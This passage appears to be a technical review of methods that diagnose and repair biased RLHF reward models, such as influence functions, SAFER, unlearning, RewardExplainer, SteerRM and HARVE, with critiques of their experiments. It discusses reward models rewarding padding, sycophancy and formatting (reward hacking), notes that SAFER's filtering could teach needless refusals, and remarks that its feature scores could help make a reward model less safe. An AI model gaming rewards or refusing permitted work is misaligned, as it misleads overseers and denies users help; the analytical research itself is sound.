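According to the table, swapping all 100 labels at the top of the length ranking would fix 47 and break 38, a net gain of nine. Dropping those pairs would remove 47 bad labels but also 38 good ones. These are the 100 most suspicious of 15,000 pairs, so the share of wrong labels is presumably lower further down the list, and at some point swapping would do more harm than good. A developer with time to read the flagged pairs would do much better. The ranking is clearly useful for this, since errors are three to four times as common among the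 pairs it flags for length as in a random sample.

### Does the reward model improve?

Min and colleagues also retrained the reward model after swapping the labels of the highest-ranked pairs, but they didn't test removing those pairs. They measured accuracy on two parts of the validation data, one in which the chosen response is shorter ("Concise", 2,629 pairs) and one in which it is longer ("Verbose", 3,492 pairs). The last column below averages the two accuracies, weighted by number of pairs.

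| Training labels | Concise | Verbose | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| + top 3.28% swapped | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| + top 6.56% swapped | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| + top 9.84% swapped | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Accuracy on the Concise pairs rose by 14 points, passing that of the reward model trained on the original labels. Min and colleagues suggest that the extra swaps corrected errors already in the dataset. But they chose the label swaps because influences computed on these same Concise pairs predicted a lower loss on them, so the gain mainly confirms the calculation. Accuracy fell by 7 points on the Verbose pairs, which played no part in the choice.

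The combined accuracy is more worrying. Every reward model in the table, including the one trained on the original labels, scored below 50%, slightly worse than a coin toss at predicting which response people preferred. The model trained on the original labels was also more accurate on Concise pairs than on Verbose ones. One would expect the opposite, since people chose the longer response in most of the validation data. Something may have gone wrong in the training or the scoring, and we can't conclude much from the table until someone explains these results.

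The sycophancy results look better, but they rest on only 321 pairs. The reward model got 206 of them right with the planted bias, 225 after the largest round of label swaps and 218 with the original labels. The gain again came entirely from the pairs used to compute the influences. Neither experiment included a control that swapped the same number of labels at random.

In another experiment, Min and colleagues corrected the labeller's scoring weights instead of individual labels. They simulated an expert and a non-expert who gave different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity when scoring responses as a weighted sum. The two agreed on about 73% of 8,218 pairs from HelpSteer2. The researchers used influences computed on 432 expert-labelled pairs to split the non-expert's labels into a more harmful half and a less harmful half, then fitted a linear classifier to this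 split to get new weights. The non-expert's agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%, but the accuracy of the reward model trained on the new labels rose by only 2.2%.

Both labellers are formulas, and the correction has the same linear form as the error, so real labellers would be harder to correct. Still, much better labels improved the reward model only slightly, so a study that reports only how many labels it fixed may overstate how much the correction helped.

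### Dropping pairs with sparse features

Influence functions need a validation set. SAFER, a method Shi and colleagues built around safety, uses the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. They trained two reward models, one built on Llama 3.2 1B and one on Llama 3.2 3B, on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each reward model's activations from three-quarters of the way through the network, and read the features at the last token of every sentence.

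For each feature $i$, they add up its activity over all the chosen responses ($h_i^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and compute

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. The 32 safety features they selected have a large $|s_i|$. Those with a positive $s_i$ count as safe and those with a negative one as unsafe. The score of a response is the total activity of its safe features minus that of its unsafe ones, divided by its length in tokens, and the score of a pair is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Pairs with the lowest scores are those in which the labeller seems to have chosen the less safe response, and SAFER drops them.

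In one low-scoring pair, someone asks how to use another person's personal information without getting caught. The chosen response gives advice, and the rejected one discourages the person from doing it. Dropping this pair from a safety dataset makes sense.

Other examples from the paper are less reassuring. In one, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The chosen response suggests foreboding and dark description, while the rejected one refuses to help with harming living beings. The label is plainly right, but the pair scores −1.39. Dropping many such pairs could teach a reward model to favour needless refusals.

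SAFER also derives its measure of safety from the labels it is supposed to check. The sign of $s_i$ depends on what most labellers chose, so SAFER finds pairs that go against the dataset's general pattern and would miss an error that most labellers shared. It counts one feature as unsafe even though the paper describes that feature as active in text about avoiding violence and showing respect. If most labellers had favoured padded answers to journey questions, a similar method for correctness would treat spelled-out working as a good feature and drop the pairs in which a labeller chose the short, correct answer.

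Shi and colleagues checked that one feature affects the score. Multiplying its activity by five raised the scores of 20 chosen responses to safety prompts by an average of 1.04, and those of 20 ordinary chat responses by an average of 0.02.

In the main experiment, they dropped between 2% and 10% of the pairs, trained new reward models and measured their accuracy on RewardBench. For comparison, they also tried dropping random pairs and ranking pairs by the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses. With nothing dropped, the 1B model scored 92.3% on safety and 89.4% on chat, and the 3B model scored 94.9% and 89.1%. Each cell in the table gives safety accuracy, then chat accuracy.

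| | 2% dropped | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, random | 92.6 / 89.9 | 93.0 / 91.1 | 92.0 / 89.9 | 92.8 / 89.9 | 91.2 / 90.5 |
| 1B, reward gap | 92.7 / 89.4 | 92.8 / 88.8 | 92.2 / 89.4 | 93.0 / 89.8 | 92.2 / 88.8 |
| 1B, SAFER | 93.1 / 90.7 | 94.2 / 90.8 | 93.3 / 90.5 | 93.4 / 90.1 | 93.4 / 88.8 |
| 3B, random | 94.6 / 89.7 | 94.3 / 92.7 | 94.7 / 90.5 | 94.7 / 89.1 | 94.1 / 89.9 |
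| 3B, reward gap | 95.4 / 90.6 | 94.5 / 91.9 | 94.7 / 90.5 | 94.8 / 90.9 | 94.3 / 90.2 |
| 3B, SAFER | 95.4 / 90.2 | 96.5 / 90.9 | 95.6 / 91.0 | 96.0 / 92.1 | 95.8 / 91.3 |

SAFER has the highest safety accuracy in every column. Averaged over the five columns, it beats random removal by 1.2 points in the 1B model and 1.3 points in the 3B model, or about nine or ten of RewardBench's 740 safety pairs. That difference may or may not exceed the variation between training runs. Chat accuracy hardly differs between the arms. This is a better experiment than Min and colleagues' retraining because it includes random removal as a control.

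Elsewhere, however, the same paper gives SAFER's safety accuracy with 8% of the data dropped as 92.9% instead of 93.4% for the 1B model, and 94.8% instead of 96.0% for the 3B model. With these lower figures, SAFER's lead at 8% almost disappears.

The size of the gain also depends on the settings. Shi and colleagues tried eleven variants on the 1B model, with a different layer, number of features, autoencoder size, sparsity or value of $C$. Averaged over the same five columns, ten of the eleven beat random removal, so the method's advantage does not depend on one particular configuration. Two variants did better than the published settings, but the average lead across all eleven was 0.5 points, less than half the lead of the published settings. A developer applying the method to new data would not know the best settings in advance, and so should expect a lead closer to 0.5 points.

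They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, rate the pairs directly. Removing the pairs it picked worked no better than removing random pairs in the 1B model. This suggests that the features carried information that GPT-4o-mini missed when it read the text, though a stronger rater would be a harder test. The feature scores could also help someone who wanted to make a reward model less safe.

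### Describing a whole dataset

Influence functions and SAFER both depend on the developer knowing what to look for. A developer who doesn't know could learn what to suspect from a description of the whole dataset. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives readable principles from existing preference data and uses language models as annotators to test how well the principles account for the labels. People can then inspect the principles for biases. *From Weights to Words* (2026) cites a related paper on learning interpretable descriptions of preference data, *What's in my human feedback?* (2025), by Movva, Milli, Min and Pierson.

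For journey times, one such principle might be "choose the response that shows more working". This would alert a developer to padding if they had never thought about it. But it describes a tendency across thousands of pairs, and some of the labels that fit it will be right, because the answer with more working is often the better one. In the two-parameter example, the principle fits 15 of the 20 labels, but nine of those are good, so a developer who dropped every pair that fits would lose more good labels than bad. Such a principle is therefore more useful for deciding what a validation set should contain, and an influence function can then pick out the pairs to remove or relabel.

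### Working back from a policy's bad answers

None of these experiments trained a policy. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, starting from an existing policy's unsatisfactory answers. They trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way, then had the policy answer 500 held-out prompts. They counted an answer as unsatisfactory if a separate, publicly available reward model scored it below a threshold, which they set by judging 50 answers themselves. Between 24% and 29% of the policy's answers fell below the threshold.

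For each bad answer, they look for the training pairs responsible. The score of a response is again $w_r^{\top} h$, up to a constant. For training pair $j$, let $d_j$ be the chosen response's final activation minus the rejected one's. Training makes $w_r^{\top} d_j$ large. If the bad answer's activation $\bar h$ is a weighted average of some of these differences, then its score is the same weighted average of those pairs' score gaps:

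$$\bar h = \sum_j \omega_j d_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_r^{\top}\bar h = \sum_j \omega_j\, w_r^{\top} d_j, \qquad \omega_j \ge 0,\ \ \sum_j \omega_j = 1$$

The algorithm sorts the training pairs by the distance from $d_j$ to $\bar h$ and adds them, nearest first, until some average of their $d_j$ equals $\bar h$. If no average over the whole training set equals $\bar h$, the algorithm uses the closest point that is such an average, and it then explains that point's score instead of the answer's.

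This measures similarity rather than harm, as the two-parameter example shows. There, the activation of a long wrong answer is $(1, 0)$, because the answer is long but not correct. That point is halfway between $(1, -1)$, the difference for a pair in which the labeller wrongly chose the long answer, and $(1, 1)$, the difference for a pair in which the labeller rightly chose a long correct answer over a short wrong one. The method therefore assigns both pairs equal blame, although the first had an influence of 2.0 and the second had an influence of zero.

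Liu and colleagues' own example is similar. A user asks what to wear to a job interview at a coffee shop, and the policy suggests leggings and a cropped sweater. One of the pairs the algorithm identifies is about comfortable casual trousers, and the researchers point out that the advice in it is good for the person who asked.

They then make the reward model "unlearn" the identified pairs, which number between 836 and 1,073, or just over 2% of its training data. They do this by reversing gradient descent on those pairs, which lowers the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. This is stronger than removing the pairs, because it pushes the reward model in the same direction as swapping their labels would. It also has no natural stopping point. The gradient from a swapped label shrinks as the reward model's scores come to match that label, whereas the reversed gradient grows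 as the scores move away from the original label. Liu and colleagues prefer this to dropping the pairs and retraining, partly because retraining takes a lot of computation and partly because pairs that mislead on one prompt may help on others.

They fine-tuned the policy with the altered reward model only on the prompts the policy had answered badly, and penalised any change in its behaviour on the others. They tested this on dialogue and summarisation, starting from policies trained with PPO or with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers to new test prompts with those of the model before any reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of comparisons that each policy won.

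| Task and policy | PPO | PPO + unlearning | ReMax | ReMax + unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, OPT 1.3B | 68.0% | 78.5% | 66.9% | 76.1% |
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 67.5% | 76.5% | 66.8% | 80.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 70.4% | 79.2% | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| Summaries, Llama 2 7B | 68.4% | 72.5% | 67.9% | 78.1% |

The gains range from 4 to 13 points on prompts that were not used in the repair. These are the largest effects of any study here, and they were measured on the policy. Judging with a public reward model gave similar results, but that model had also been used to identify the unsatisfactory answers, so GPT-4's judgments are better evidence.

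The improved answers don't show that the explanations are faithful, although Liu and colleagues conclude that they do. Apart from the explanation, the policies with unlearning also had extra training, that training concentrated on prompts where the policy was weak, and a second reward model had identified those prompts. Any of these differences could have improved the answers by itself.

The results hint that the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. On the prompts that the original policy had answered badly, the new policy beat it in 73% to 81% of GPT-4's comparisons. On all 500 validation prompts, it won 69% to 75%. Given how many of the original answers were unsatisfactory, the new policy must have won roughly 67% to 74% of the comparisons on the prompts that the original had answered well. Liu and colleagues read the lower overall figure as a sign of slight damage on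 those prompts, but a policy that wins two-thirds of the comparisons has improved, even though the training penalised any change on them. Perhaps removing the cause of the bad answers improved the other answers too, or perhaps GPT-4 prefers the way a further round of training changes a policy's answers.

The penalty also matters a great deal. Without it, the new policy won 84% to 92% of comparisons on the prompts previously answered badly, but only 32% to 46% over the whole validation set. Training an unrestricted policy with the altered reward model therefore made most answers worse, even though the pairs and the unlearning were chosen by the same method.

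Liu and colleagues compared their policies only with the PPO and ReMax policies they started from. Testing whether the choice of pairs mattered would require repeating the procedure with the same prompts, penalty and amount of training, but unlearning a thousand random pairs. If that policy also won about 78% of its comparisons, the explanation would have contributed nothing.

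## Can an explanation guide the repair of a faulty reward model?

A developer can also repair the finished reward model instead of changing the preference data, either by fine-tuning it on new pairs that contradict the fault or by editing the network. In both cases, the explanation has to describe the fault precisely enough for the developer to write those pairs or choose what to edit. The results so far come from reward-model benchmarks, not from policies trained with the repaired model.

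### Describing the fault

He and colleagues use RewardExplainer to explain reward models and then repair them. Their explainer, a language model with between 4 and 12 billion parameters, reads two responses and writes short descriptions, which they call "mechanisms", of what the higher-scoring response does more of.

GPT-4o first writes mechanisms for 4,825 pairs of responses, and the explainer is then trained to imitate them. This teaches the explainer the format but little about the reward model, because GPT-4o is told only which response scored higher, so its mechanisms are guesses about why.

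The next stage uses the reward model's scores to grade such guesses. For each of 4,000 pairs, He and colleagues sample the explainer four times. A language model confirms that a mechanism is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the lower-scoring one, and picks out the phrases that show it. It then uses those phrases to make the edits for the two checks described earlier, adding the mechanism to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A score change of any size in the expected direction counts as a pass.

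For each pair, He and colleagues put the passing mechanisms in one set, $M^+$, and an equal number of failures in another, $M^-$. They then train the explainer by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes $M^+$ more probable relative to $M^-$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(M^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(M^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(M^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(M^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the explainer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and $\beta$ controls how far $\pi$ can move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss has the Bradley–Terry form, with the change in log-probability in place of the reward.

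The test covered three mechanisms for each of 300 new pairs. On the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the best explainer had a pass rate of 48.44%, compared with 35.57% for GPT-4o. Before DPO, when it had only been trained to imitate GPT-4o, the same explainer reached 32.33%, so its lead over GPT-4o came from the reward model's feedback. The best explainers also beat GPT-4o on two other reward models, by 45.32% to 38.11% on RM-Mistral-7B and by 41.43% to 35.00% on Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B.

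One of the paper's examples closely resembles the train question. The prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1, and both responses are wrong. One works through two steps to reach 24, and RM-Mistral scores it 4.81. The other gives 4 with no working and scores 2.39. According to the explainer, the first response scores higher because it explains the solution step by step. Adding steps to the short answer raises its score by 1.31. Removing them from the long answer lowers its score by 3.59, which is more than the original gap between the two.

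Other passes are weaker evidence, because the edits sometimes change more than the mechanism. In another example, someone asks why waves are always on land, and the low-scoring response ends with an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon. The mechanism is "invites the user to specify the type of wave". The edit replaces the question about the moon with one about types of wave, and the score rises by 2.47. Some of that rise may come from removing the irrelevant question.

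### Writing pairs against the fault

Not every mechanism that passes is a fault. To find likely faults, He and colleagues take 50 preference pairs per reward model and keep a mechanism only if it passes both checks and comes from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then merges and filters what is left. For RM-Mistral this gave six suspected biases:

- padding the answer with repetition;
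- polished, expert-sounding wording ("You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%");
- restating the user's own details;
- broadening the answer beyond the question;
- more assertive wording ("should expect" instead of "can expect");
- adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges.

Fifty pairs is a small sample from which to identify six biases. If RM-Mistral disagreed with people on a quarter of them, all six biases would come from about a dozen pairs.

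For each bias, He and colleagues sample 500 pairs from Skywork's public preference data. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response to show the bias and leaves the chosen one unchanged. In the train example, the chosen response might be "1 hour 25 minutes" and the rejected one "1 hour 35 minutes". GPT-4o would then add five sentences of working to the wrong answer. A separate GPT-4o call keeps the pair only if the chosen response is still better and the bias appears only in the rejected one. Most pairs fail this check or a length limit. This left 775 pairs for RM-Mistral (about a quarter of the 3,000 that six biases would supply), 811 for FsfairX and 528 for Skywork.

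He and colleagues mix these pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones and fine-tune the reward model on the mixture for three epochs. Training on the rewritten pairs penalises the model whenever the added bias raises the worse answer's score.

### How much of the gain comes from the explanation?

Any extra training could improve a reward model, so He and colleagues include a control that fine-tunes the same model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. They compare the conditions on three benchmarks.

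The first of these, RewardHackBench, was introduced in *HARVE* by Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), who are not the Liu, Xu and colleagues who tested unlearning. It has 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one. For 784 pairs, two attorneys drafted or revised questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer at almost the same length to contain one flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an earlier test of instruction-following. Of the 1,203 pairs, He and colleagues use the 967 in the test split. Two of their paper's six authors also worked on RewardHackBench.

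JudgeBiasBench also tests for biases, while JudgeBench tests general ability to judge answers. The last two columns of the table below split the total change into the part that ordinary data also produced and the part that appeared only with targeted data.

| | Before | General data | Targeted data | Change from general data | Further change from targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RewardHackBench** | | | | | |
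| FsfairX | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 | +4.55 | +3.07 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 | +6.00 | +2.48 |
| Skywork | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 | +0.62 | +0.41 |
| **JudgeBiasBench** | | | | | |
| FsfairX | 62.59 | 65.13 | 70.41 | +2.54 | +5.28 |
| RM-Mistral | 69.04 | 70.10 | 74.54 | +1.06 | +4.44 |
| Skywork | 75.77 | 76.36 | 76.64 | +0.59 | +0.28 |
| **JudgeBench** | | | | | |
| FsfairX | 58.57 | 59.43 | 60.29 | +0.86 | +0.86 |
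| RM-Mistral | 63.51 | 61.60 | 62.18 | −1.91 | +0.58 |
| Skywork | 70.69 | 71.47 | 70.29 | +0.78 | −1.18 |

On RewardHackBench, targeting accounts for 3.1 points of FsfairX's 7.6-point gain, 2.5 of RM-Mistral's 8.5 and 0.4 of Skywork's 1.0. Without the control, a reader would have credited the explanation with roughly three times what it contributed. Targeting accounts for a larger share of the gains on JudgeBiasBench, with 5.3 of 7.8 points for FsfairX and 4.4 of 5.5 for RM-Mistral. Skywork gained less than a point there in total. Its developer also produced the ordinary preference data, so the model may have had little left to learn from either arm.

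The repair had mixed effects on JudgeBench scores, which should show whether it damaged anything else. With targeted data, FsfairX gained 1.7 points over its unrepaired version, while RM-Mistral lost 1.3 and Skywork lost 0.4. Ordinary data lowered RM-Mistral's score slightly more than targeted data did, but it raised Skywork's.

Across RewardHackBench's five categories, training on ordinary data helped mostly with off-topic answers, which respond to a different question from the one asked. This category accounted for 36 of the 44 additional pairs that FsfairX got right after that training, and 50 of the 58 for RM-Mistral. Targeted training improved most on ordinary data in the sycophancy category, where both FsfairX and RM-Mistral got 13 more pairs right. Part of that difference arose because ordinary data had made both models worse in this category. Compared with the unrepaired models, targeted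 training led to 8 more correct sycophancy pairs for FsfairX and 2 more for RM-Mistral, but 5 fewer for Skywork.

Targeted data did no better than ordinary data in the Style category, where good writing hides a flaw, and was one or two pairs worse in two of the three models. Most of the biases that He and colleagues found in RM-Mistral are matters of style, so one would expect the largest effect there. The Style pairs come from LLMBar and may not contain the features that trigger these biases. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that targeted data worked by removing the biases it was meant to fix.

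Targeting's lead over ordinary data also needs to be compared with the variation between tests of the same model. Liu, Bo and colleagues tested the same unmodified FsfairX and RM-Mistral on the same 967 pairs and got 71.77% and 71.04%, where He and colleagues got 70.22% for both. These gaps of 15 and 8 pairs presumably come from details such as numerical precision or prompt formatting. Targeting's lead is 30 pairs for FsfairX, 24 for RM-Mistral and 4 for Skywork, so it is probably real for the first two models and unproven for Skywork. He and colleagues trained the explainer with three random seeds, but they report only one repair result per model.

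### Would a list of known biases have done as well?

The control rules out the amount of data as the cause, but the targeted pairs differ from ordinary ones in other ways. GPT-4o wrote their rejected responses and confirmed that the chosen responses were better, a check that ordinary pairs did not have to pass. Training on such pairs might improve a reward model whichever biases they contained. One could test this by running the same procedure with a standard list of biases, written without examining the reward model, but neither the main experiments nor the appendix does so.

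Such a list might well do as good a job, because the six biases found in RM-Mistral are mostly familiar. Padding and expert-sounding wording are close to the length and jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues had already tested. Although the explainer doesn't have to choose from fixed categories, the prompt for its initial training gives examples of shortcuts that a reward model might take, including unnecessary length, redundancy, prestige language and confidence. Three of the six biases more or less match these examples. About a fifth of the explainer's training pairs also came from datasets built around reward hacking, including Bharadwaj and colleagues' own.

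The best argument for examining the particular reward model is that a repair based on a standard list can make its errors worse. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models score a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. Adding padding to the rejected responses would make such a model penalize padding even more. The method of He and colleagues would avoid this, because padding would fail its check on a reward model that already penalizes it. But a developer could easily apply the same check to each item of a standard list without training an explainer.

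Several other methods start from a list of biases to correct. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the last layer of a reward model to reduce its dependence on predefined attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) intervenes while the model is scoring to reduce five style biases, including length and the number of paragraphs. He and colleagues did not compare their repair with such methods.

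Researchers can also search for unlisted biases without training an explainer. In *Automatically finding reward model biases* (2026), Atticus Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy use language models to propose biases and test them over repeated rounds. According to He and colleagues, this work concentrates on identifying biases, so it doesn't provide evidence that acting on its findings improves anything. The method would make a good comparison arm, because the biases it finds could go through the same rewriting and fine-tuning.

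### Editing out a preference for formatting

Editing is faster than fine-tuning because it doesn't require retraining the reward model. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses editing to weaken reward models' preference for Markdown, the markup that produces bold text, headings and lists.

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write answers in Markdown and then strip out the markup without changing the words. After filtering, 500 pairs remained, 125 each for code, mathematics, reasoning and chat. They ran both versions of each answer through the reward model and decomposed its activations with public sparse autoencoders. Other researchers had trained these autoencoders, which have 131,072 features per layer, on the ordinary language model Llama 3.1 8B. Sun and colleagues used only the first ten layers because the autoencoders reproduced the reward model's activations poorly in later layers.

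For feature $j$ and pair $i$, let $d_{i,j}$ be the feature's average strength over the Markdown answer minus its average strength over the plain one. The feature's score is

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar\mu_j$ and $\bar\sigma_j$ are the mean and spread of $d_{i,j}$ over the pairs, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A high score means that Markdown strengthens the feature by a large and consistent amount. Sun and colleagues select the ten highest-scoring features. During scoring, they set these features to zero, decode the rest back into an activation and pass that on to the next layer.

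The features do seem to concern formatting. One responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text, and others to headings and code blocks. Most of the high-ranking features are in layers 1 to 3, where one would expect a network to process punctuation.

Sun and colleagues tested the edit on six reward models with RM-Bench, which compares right and wrong answers in different styles. The wrong answer has the better formatting on the Hard split, the right answer usually does on the Easy split, and both have the same formatting on the Normal split. Average accuracy across the six models rose by 7.3 points on Hard but fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal.

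Any weakening of a preference for formatting would produce this pattern. Let $c$ be the right answer's lead on content and $f$ the bonus for formatting. The right answer then wins when

$$c + f > 0 \ \text{(Easy)}, \qquad c > 0 \ \text{(Normal)}, \qquad c - f > 0 \ \text{(Hard)}$$

Suppose that the reward model scores the correct journey time 0.5 higher than a wrong one on content, and adds 0.8 for formatting. On Hard, where only the wrong answer has bold text and headings, the wrong answer wins by 0.3. Halving the formatting bonus to 0.4 makes the right answer win by 0.1. On another question, the reward model misjudges the content and scores the right answer 0.6 lower than the wrong one. On Easy, where only the right answer is formatted, the right answer won by 0.2 before the edit and loses by 0.2 after it. The edit doesn't change how the reward model judges content on either question.

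We can also predict roughly how large the changes should be. If $c$ follows a bell curve, the average accuracies before the edit (88.1% on Easy and 46.2% on Hard) imply that formatting was worth 0.64 standard deviations of $c$. The accuracies afterwards (83.0% and 53.5%) imply 0.43, so the edit removed about a third of the preference. That reduction alone would raise Hard by 8.2 points and lower Easy by 4.6. Hard gains more than Easy loses because more of its pairs are close to a tie. The average over the three splits would therefore rise slightly even if the reward model had become no better at judging content.

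Accuracy on the Normal split, the cleanest test of content, fell by 0.2 to 2.2 points in all six models. So the edit made the reward models less sensitive to formatting but slightly less accurate on this split. That could be worthwhile when training a policy, which can easily learn to add headings to wrong answers. But people do like some formatting, so the best formatting bonus may not be zero.

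The effect is sensitive to which features Sun and colleagues choose. When they selected features for one reward model using 1,000 pairs instead of 500, nine of the ten stayed the same, but the gain on Hard fell from 9.2 points to 6.8. With 100 pairs, six stayed the same and the gain was 1.4 points. They also don't compare the edit with removing ten random features, which matters because the autoencoder's imperfect decoding changes the scores even when nothing is removed.

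Sun and colleagues found ten features in a Skywork reward model and removed the same ten from the other five models. Accuracy on Hard rose in all five, which they take as evidence that the features transfer. The experiment is also the most informative comparison here, because it shows what happens when someone edits a reward model using another model's explanation. The table gives accuracy on the Normal split.

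| Reward model | Unedited | Own features removed | Skywork's features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 73.4 | 71.2 | 70.0 |
| URM | 73.7 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Base RM | 73.3 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct RM | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.7 |
| Tulu 3 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 63.4 |

The borrowed features did more damage in four of the five models. In Tulu 3, they lowered accuracy on Easy from 91.9% to 54.2%, below its new accuracy on Hard, so the edit turned a preference for Markdown into a slight preference against it. This is the paper's best evidence that an explanation of the particular reward model is useful, although most of it comes from Tulu 3.

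Sun and colleagues also tried the method on a Gemma-based reward model, with similar results. They then tested it on politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 pairs reduced a Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Removing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

### Is the sparse autoencoder necessary?

A simpler edit doesn't use the autoencoder. It subtracts $d_\ell$, the average difference between the Markdown and plain activations at layer $\ell$, from every activation at that layer during scoring: $h'_\ell = h_\ell - d_\ell$. When Sun and colleagues tested this edit for comparison, average accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to guessing. They conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features.

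However, they subtracted the full difference and don't report trying other strengths. Subtracting it at several layers could also remove it more than once. Each layer adds to a running total, so the difference at one layer includes most of the difference at the layer before.

Two of the six models show clear signs that too much was subtracted. The Skywork model's accuracy was 20.8% on Easy and 81.5% on Hard, so it now preferred plain text even more strongly than it had preferred Markdown before the edit. Somewhere between no subtraction and the full amount, there must be a strength at which it has no preference either way. The edit might still damage the scoring of content at that strength, since accuracy on Normal fell to 54.0% at full strength, but an experiment with a single setting can't show whether it does. For SteerRM, Sun and colleagues did try several settings, varying the number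 of features from 5 to 50 on RM-Bench itself, although the main results use ten, which was not the best value.

HARVE, the repair method that Liu, Bo and colleagues published with RewardHackBench, suggests that average differences can work when someone tunes the strength. It edits only the reward head, $w_r$. For each reward model, they choose the three or four professional subcategories with the lowest accuracy. In each one, they take the training pairs on which the model wrongly preferred the hacked response and average the difference in final activations, hacked minus good. This gives a direction $v_k$ for each subcategory $k$. If $P$ is the projection onto the space that these directions span, the new reward head is

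$$w_r^{\text{new}} = w_r - \alpha P w_r$$

The score along each direction therefore becomes $(1-\alpha)$ times its original value. At $\alpha = 1$, hacked responses in this group score the same as good ones on average, so the good response still loses many of the pairs. For the good response to win on average, $\alpha$ must be above 1, which makes the reward head penalize whatever distinguishes the hacked responses. Liu, Bo and colleagues selected values of $\alpha$ from 1.10 to 2.50.

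The two-parameter reward model for journey times gave a weight of 1.30 to length and 0.90 to correctness, so a long wrong answer scored 0.40 higher than a short right one. The direction from the right answer to the wrong one is $(1, -1)$, up to scale, and the part of the weight vector along it is $(0.2, -0.2)$. Subtracting this part once gives $(1.10, 1.10)$, and the two answers tie. Subtracting 1.25 times this part gives $(1.05, 1.15)$, and the short right answer scores 0.10 higher. The edit raises the weight on correctness as well as lowering the weight on length, because the two answers differ in both.

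HARVE is less of an explanation method than it may seem, because nobody has to know what the directions mean and the information comes from labelled examples of the same failures that the benchmark tests. Accuracy on the selected subcategories rose by an average of 21.1 points according to the paper's text, or 24.0 according to its table. Accuracy on the other subcategories rose in five reward models and fell in three, although the text reports an improvement in all eight.

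Liu and colleagues also compared the edit with fine-tuning the reward model on the same examples mixed with ordinary pairs. The edit performed much better on the selected subcategories, but its advantage over all 967 test pairs was sometimes tiny. The next table combines the category scores for the two reward models that He and colleagues also repaired.

| Accuracy on RewardHackBench | FsfairX | RM-Mistral |
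|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired, as He and colleagues measured it | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Unrepaired, as Liu and colleagues measured it | 71.8% | 71.0% |
| General data | 74.8% | 76.2% |
| RewardExplainer's targeted data | 77.8% | 78.7% |
| Fine-tuning on examples from RewardHackBench | 78.3% | 80.2% |
| HARVE | 78.8% | 80.5% |

HARVE beat fine-tuning by five pairs on FsfairX and two on RM-Mistral. RewardExplainer came within two points of both without using any examples from the benchmark. But its repair used far more training pairs, so the comparison is only rough.

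Liu and colleagues also report gains on RM-Bench, including 20.7 points for RM-Mistral, and take them as a sign that the edit carries over to other domains. But they used only the Hard split, on which any reward model improves if it loses its preference for formatting or acquires the opposite one. RM-Mistral had the strongest edit, with $\alpha = 2.50$, and without the Easy and Normal splits, one can't tell whether the model became better at judging answers. Liu and colleagues also took RM-Bench into account when selecting $\alpha$, so the benchmark was not an independent test.

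One of their analyses bears on whether a generic diagnosis is useful. They estimated a general style direction by comparing long answers with short ones, then removed only that direction. Accuracy on the selected subcategories fell by 0.8 points on average, whereas it rose by 16.7 points when they removed the full directions. A broad edit against style therefore did not fix these faults, but an edit based on examples of them did. This only approximates the missing comparison between a standard list and a specific explanation, because the style direction is a crude substitute for a list and the full directions had the advantage of labelled failures.

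Edits of this kind probably can't repair every fault. Fein and colleagues divide reward models' failures into those that a linear edit corrects and those that it doesn't. They report that their edit reduced the simpler biases it targeted, needed little labelled data, and didn't make the reward models worse overall.

### Building the features into the reward model

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* makes editing easier by designing the reward model around the features. Its method, SARM, trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of a Llama 3 model, discards all the later layers and computes the score directly from the feature strengths $z_i$:

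$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

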